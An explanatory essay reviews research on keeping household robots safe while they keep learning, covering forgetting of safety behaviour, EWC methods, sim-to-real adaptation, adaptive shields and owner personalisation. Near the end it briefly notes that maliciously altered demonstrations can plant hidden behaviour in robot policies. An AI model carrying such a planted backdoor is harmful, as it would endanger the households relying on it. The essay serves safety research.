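Finally, the owner starts to praise the robot after quick sessions, and its software adds 3 points to the reward each time. This raises the Lagrange multiplier at which carrying fast and carrying carefully score equally from 50 to 125. If the multiplier stays at 50, the robot always carries fast and has 0.05 hard collisions per session, two and a half times the budget. An ordinary Lagrangian update would eventually raise the multiplier to 125, but with a learning rate of 1 this would take 2,500 fast sessions, with about 125 hard collisions.

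### How new training overwrites caution

A neural network uses the same weights in many situations, so training for one can change what the robot does in another. If the family packs away its wine glasses and the robot practises for months with plastic cups, the new data has no examples where a gentle grip matters. The robot may then crush the next wine glass it picks up. This loss of earlier learning is called *catastrophic forgetting*.

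A common remedy, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), makes it costly to change weights that mattered for earlier tasks. It adds this penalty to the training objective:

(k / 2) × Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is a weight's current value, θᵢ* is its value after the earlier task, and k sets how strong the penalty is. The importance Fᵢ measures how strongly the policy's choices in that task depended on the weight. With k = 1, moving a weight by 0.2 adds 0.2 to the penalty if its importance is 10, but only 0.002 if its importance is 0.1.

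In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) compared eight methods in simulation to test whether existing methods can keep a robot both skilled and safe through such changes. In one benchmark, a two-legged runner with a speed limit repeatedly lost a leg and got it back. In another, the same happened to a four-legged robot, which lost two legs at a time. In the third, which was closer to housework, a robot arm had to turn off a tap, push a button and close a drawer, then do all three again, without tipping a coffee mug in its way. This benchmark measured safety by the mug's tilt in degrees at each step.

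Two of the methods were the researchers' own versions of EWC. Safe EWC subtracts five times the cost from the reward. CF-EWC leaves the reward unchanged but gives less protection to weights associated with high-cost behaviour, so that later training can change them. In the table, forgetting is the drop in reward when a task returns, as a share of the reward the robot had gained by learning that task.

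| Method | Runner: reward | Runner: forgetting | Runner: cost in training | Mug: success | Mug: cost in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 | 89% | 112,210 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 | 88% | 130,253 |
| CF-EWC | 2,067 | 0.22 | 6,294 | 79% | 126,259 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 | 85% | 68,818 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,554 | 0.28 | 831 | 12% | 55,758 |
| PID Lagrangian | 1,488 | 0.24 | 577 | 1% | 18,057 |
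| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 | 14% | 25,014 |

The eighth method, which mixes old experience into each update, earned little reward on the runner and ran out of memory on the other benchmarks.

Plain EWC hardly reduced the runner's cost, because protecting old weights does not make a robot act safely if it never learned to. Safe EWC had the lowest cost on both walking robots and earned about as much reward as the constrained methods. With the mug, however, it completed only 14% of its tasks. A robot that seldom reaches the tap has few chances to tip the mug, so its low cost there is weak evidence that it retained safe behavior. The fixed penalty may have been too strong for this task, since the robot lost 450 points for every step the mug was on its side.

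The clearest sign that a robot can forget how to act safely came from CPO. Its safety cost jumped when the arm switched from the tap to the button, although the rule about the mug had not changed. The cost jumped again when the button task returned, even though the arm had already practised it. The second jump is stronger evidence of forgetting, because the first could mean only that the arm had not yet learned a safe path to the button.

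Forgetting looks like a real problem for constrained methods, but these results don't establish a reliable cure. The mug costs varied so much between runs and tasks that the standard deviation was often larger than the average. Coursey and colleagues also limited only the robot's average cost, and they told it when each task changed, whereas a home robot would have to notice the new rug by itself.

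### Safe continual domain adaptation on a real arm

*Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Josifovski, Gu and colleagues, March 2025) combines constrained learning with EWC and lets a physical robot change its own policy. Training starts in simulators with widely varied joint stiffness, damping and sensor noise. The algorithm switches between reducing cost and raising reward, as CRPO does, but near the cost limit it does both at once. If the two aims conflict there, it removes from each step the part that would undo the other.

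After this training, the algorithm calculates how important each policy weight was in simulation. The real robot then continues learning with an EWC penalty that holds the important weights near their old values. The critics for reward and cost have no such penalty, so they can adjust to the real robot.

In the main test, a KUKA arm used two of its joints to reach four targets. Each episode lasted up to ten seconds, but it ended early and incurred a cost if a joint reached its safety limit. The arm practised on one target at a time, for 100 episodes each, with a cost limit a tenth as high as in simulation. Josifovski and colleagues compared four ways of adapting, with five training runs each.

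| Adaptation used | Important weights protected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | no | the arm sped up, overshot and hit its joint limits |
| Reward only | yes | the same |
| Reward and cost | no | cost fell, but the policy suited the current target at the expense of the others |
| Reward and cost | yes | cost fell more slowly, and the policy kept its general skill |

Before adaptation, the policy from simulation already hit joint limits on some of the targets. During adaptation, both methods that used cost stayed within the original simulation limit on average and gradually came down to the stricter one. Reward improved only after the cost was low enough. Josifovski and colleagues show these changes in graphs, without exact figures. After adaptation, only the full method beat the unadapted policy across all four targets on a combined measure of reward and cost. It did so partly by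 moving more slowly near a target, or by not approaching a target close to a joint limit.

The reward-only results are the best hardware evidence of what can happen when an owner praises speed. The arm had learned in simulation to respect its limits, but it began to break them when practice rewarded only reaching the target quickly. Protecting the old weights did not prevent this, so the robot has to keep counting safety cost for as long as it keeps learning.

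In a harder task, the arm had to grasp a small box on a stand without hitting the stand or exceeding a joint limit. It practised for 100 episodes, about half an hour, with the box in one position.

| Real robot | Before adaptation | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward per step | 0.126 | 0.154 |
| Average safety penalty per step | 0.1 | 0 |
| Successful grasps | 20% | 60% |

The success rates are consistent with a single test grasp from each of the five training runs. If so, successes rose from one to three, which could easily be luck. Josifovski and colleagues also don't report how many collisions happened during the 100 practice episodes.

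Their method assumes that real-world changes stay within the range the simulators covered, and it cannot detect when they don't. It might cope with the stoneware if the simulators had varied the load enough. Otherwise, the robot would keep adapting with no warning that its preparation no longer applied.

### Does harmless training weaken safety behaviour?

Language models can become less safe after further training on harmless examples, according to earlier research that *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reviews. Something similar could happen to robots that learn from recorded chores. *Actions as Language* (2025) warns that turning a vision-language model into a robot policy can overwrite the model's general knowledge. That knowledge might include the danger of mixing bleach and ammonia.

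*HazardArena* trained four robot models only on harmless tasks and tested them in simulation. It paired each harmless instruction with a hazardous one that requires nearly the same movement, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a cooktop. As the models became better at the harmless instructions, all four also became better at the hazardous ones.

The same pattern appeared on a real Franka arm. Each instruction was tested 100 times, with safe stand-ins for the dangerous elements, such as a soft mannequin for a baby. After training on harmless examples, the robot completed 46.0% of the harmless tasks and 39.6% of the hazardous ones. When the training data also contained an equal number of refusal examples, it completed 47.4% of the harmless tasks and 0.4% of the hazardous ones. Refusal training was less dependable in simulation, where the remaining failures mostly involved hazardous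 tasks that closely resembled harmless ones.

The experiment shows that harmless practice doesn't teach caution, but it can't show whether such practice removes caution, because these policies had no safety training to begin with. No source found as of early October 2026 tests a safety-trained robot policy on hardware before and after fine-tuning on harmless tasks. Josifovski and colleagues' reward-only adaptation comes closest, but the robot practised its original task and the training ignored the safety cost.

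### A shield that adjusts to the rug

The robot could instead leave its policy's weights alone and update its estimate of how the home behaves. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, use such an estimate to adjust a safety filter, or shield, while the robot works. Their dynamics model predicts the next state as a weighted sum of fixed neural networks:

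predicted next state = b₁g₁(s, a) + b₂g₂(s, a) + … + bₖgₖ(s, a)

The networks g learn in advance from many simulated environments. While working, the robot calculates only the numbers b that best fit its recent movements, which is quick enough to do between commands. One set of numbers might represent a bare floor with light plates, and another a slippery rug with stoneware. The policy also receives these numbers as an input.

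When the robot nears a hazard, the shield samples several actions from the policy and predicts the result of each. It blocks any action whose predicted distance to the limit is no greater than a margin for error. In the simplest case, the margin is twice the error bound, which the shield sets from its recent prediction errors.

Suppose a command should leave the robot's arm 6 centimetres from a glass cabinet, and the error bound is 2 centimetres. The score is 6 − (2 × 2) = 2, so the shield allows the command. When the robot moves onto a new rug, its predictions get worse and the bound rises to 4. The score falls to 6 − (2 × 4) = −2, and the robot has to choose a gentler command. After it has learned how it moves on the rug, the bound may fall to 1, and the shield would allow the original command again. The shield is weakest when the robot first moves onto the rug, because the bound still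 reflects the bare floor.

Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most

δ + ε(1 − δ)

where δ is the chance that a prediction misses by more than the bound, and ε covers steps on which the shield can't find a safe action. They set δ to 2%. Even with ε = 0, this would permit an average of one unsafe step a second at 50 commands a second. As a long-run average, it also says nothing about the first minute after a change.

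In simulations, wheeled and point-shaped robots moved among hazards while mass, friction and other physical properties varied. The tests added obstacles and used values outside the training range. The shield, combined with a training term that steers the policy away from unsafe actions, gave one of the best balances of reward and safety on every task. The result is strong because the competing methods were given the true physical values, while the shield had to infer them. The shield increased computing time per episode by 5% to 45%. It needs a formula for the distance to each hazard, and nobody has yet tested it on a physical robot.

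### Which parts should stay frozen?

Freezing a part means that the robot's own learning can't change it, although a person still could.

| Part | What freezing protects | What freezing gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | tested skills and habits | adjustment to the rug and the stoneware |
| Safety critic | knowledge of rare accidents | accurate predictions in new conditions |
| Safety filter | rules that engineers have checked | correct braking distances |
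| Cost definition | the meaning of "harm" | hazards that nobody foresaw |
| Budget | the household's choice of acceptable harm | extra caution when a baby starts to crawl |

There is a good case for freezing the policy when a separate component can handle the danger. *VLA-Stem* (2026) found that training a robot policy to respond to obstacles could disturb its handling skills without making it reliably safe. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) left the policy unchanged and added a barrier filter, which raised collision avoidance in simulation from 23.1% to 91.2% and also improved task success. The filter treats whatever the robot is holding as part of its arm, so it can allow for the shape of a taller stack of plates, but it may still misjudge the stack's weight.

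It is harder to decide whether to freeze the critic. FARL kept its critic frozen, while Josifovski and colleagues let theirs learn on the real arm. A critic that keeps learning could correct its predictions about the rug, but after months without an accident it might also get worse at predicting one. Keeping old accident records in its training data would help prevent this. A frozen critic can also become less reliable if the policy keeps changing. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Improves the Robot?*, a survey of self-improving robots, that a policy update can change both the situations a failure detector encounters and the internal signals it relies on. Engineers therefore have to recheck even an unchanged detector after a policy update.

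A safety filter can keep a fixed rule, such as "stay 10 centimetres from the cabinet", while the robot updates its measurements of the cabinet's position and the floor's friction. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes such a filter, which works with a frozen policy and updates its constraints as objects move.

Some changes to the cost definition are useful because no manufacturer can list every hazard in advance. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) describes a system that keeps a written list of safety rules and adds to it during use. The system also retrains the model that checks for violations, after a separate reviewer validates the feedback. Retraining the checker is riskier than adding a rule because it may start to miss violations. Zhou and colleagues warn that raising an alarm threshold just to reduce interruptions can hide declining safety.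 A manufacturer could guard against this by keeping a fixed set of recorded accidents and rejecting any new checker that catches fewer of them.

The total budget can also stay fixed while the robot adjusts how much of it to use at a time. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, Tomashevskiy (2026) divides the remaining budget by the remaining exposure. If the robot has 0.6 left for the evening and expects 30 more trips, each trip may use up to 0.02. The method lowers this allowance when it predicts more danger, or when conditions seem likely to change faster than the robot can adapt. On a simulated motorway merge, it led to fewer violations than fixed constraints. But the method got the traffic conditions directly from the simulator, so the test doesn't show that a robot could recognise a riskier evening.

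### Letting the owner personalise the robot

An owner's preferences about speed need not change the safety limit. The dish robot's best permitted policy is still to carry dishes fast in one session out of four, but the 3 points of praise make it harder for Lagrangian training to keep the robot at that rate. A filter or handover rule that restricts each action would protect the household while the multiplier adjusts.

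Praise should also stay out of the harm detector's training data. An owner who says "well done" after a fast session with two bumps may not have noticed the bumps or may not mind them. If the detector learns from that remark, it may stop counting bumps as harm.

Owners could safely be given more freedom to add limits than to remove them. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) studies a learned filter that takes constraints in ordinary language and works separately from the robot's policy. With such a filter, an owner could tell the robot to keep away from a grandmother's cups without any retraining. The robot would still have to refuse an instruction to ignore people's feet. A learned filter can misinterpret a new phrase, so the owner should see the robot follow the new limit before relying on it.

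Corrections need careful labels too. If the owner stops the robot and loads the last plates by hand, the episode should be recorded as a stop, not as a completed chore.

### Learning at home or waiting for the maker

The rug is a good reason for the robot to learn locally. It's already in the kitchen, the robot encounters it on every trip, and the maker has no copy of it. In Josifovski and colleagues' reaching task, 100 practice episodes on one target took at most 17 minutes. An update from the maker could take weeks, and until it arrived the robot would either keep hitting the cabinet or have to avoid the rug. Local learning can also keep recordings of the family inside the home.

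The maker can check things that the household can't. It can test an update on wine glasses that this family hasn't used since spring, and on robots whose collisions hurt nobody. It can also inspect the training data. This matters more when the maker pools recordings from many homes, because *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) reports that a small share of maliciously altered demonstrations can plant hidden behaviour without affecting ordinary task performance. A robot that judged its updates by how well it cleared the table would not detect that behaviour.

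Zhou and colleagues distinguish between accepting an update as the basis for further learning and releasing it for physical use. Before release, they want engineers to test the policy, sensing, monitor and backup controller together, on the hardware the robot will use and in the conditions where it will work. A new policy may be safe with last year's backup controller at the old speed but hand control to it too late at a higher speed. Returning to the previous version doesn't always help, since that version was already failing on the rug.

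For now, the most defensible approach is for the robot to estimate a few physical quantities at home, such as friction and load, and for the maker to change the policy's weights after testing old chores as well as new ones. If an estimate falls outside the range the maker has tested, the robot should slow down or stop using the affected skill and ask for help. This gives up some of the benefit of trial and error in the home, and the dish robot might cross the rug at walking pace for a few weeks. Letting robots learn more at home would be easier to justify if someone showed on hardware that a robot can keep changing its policy for months without acting less cautiously.
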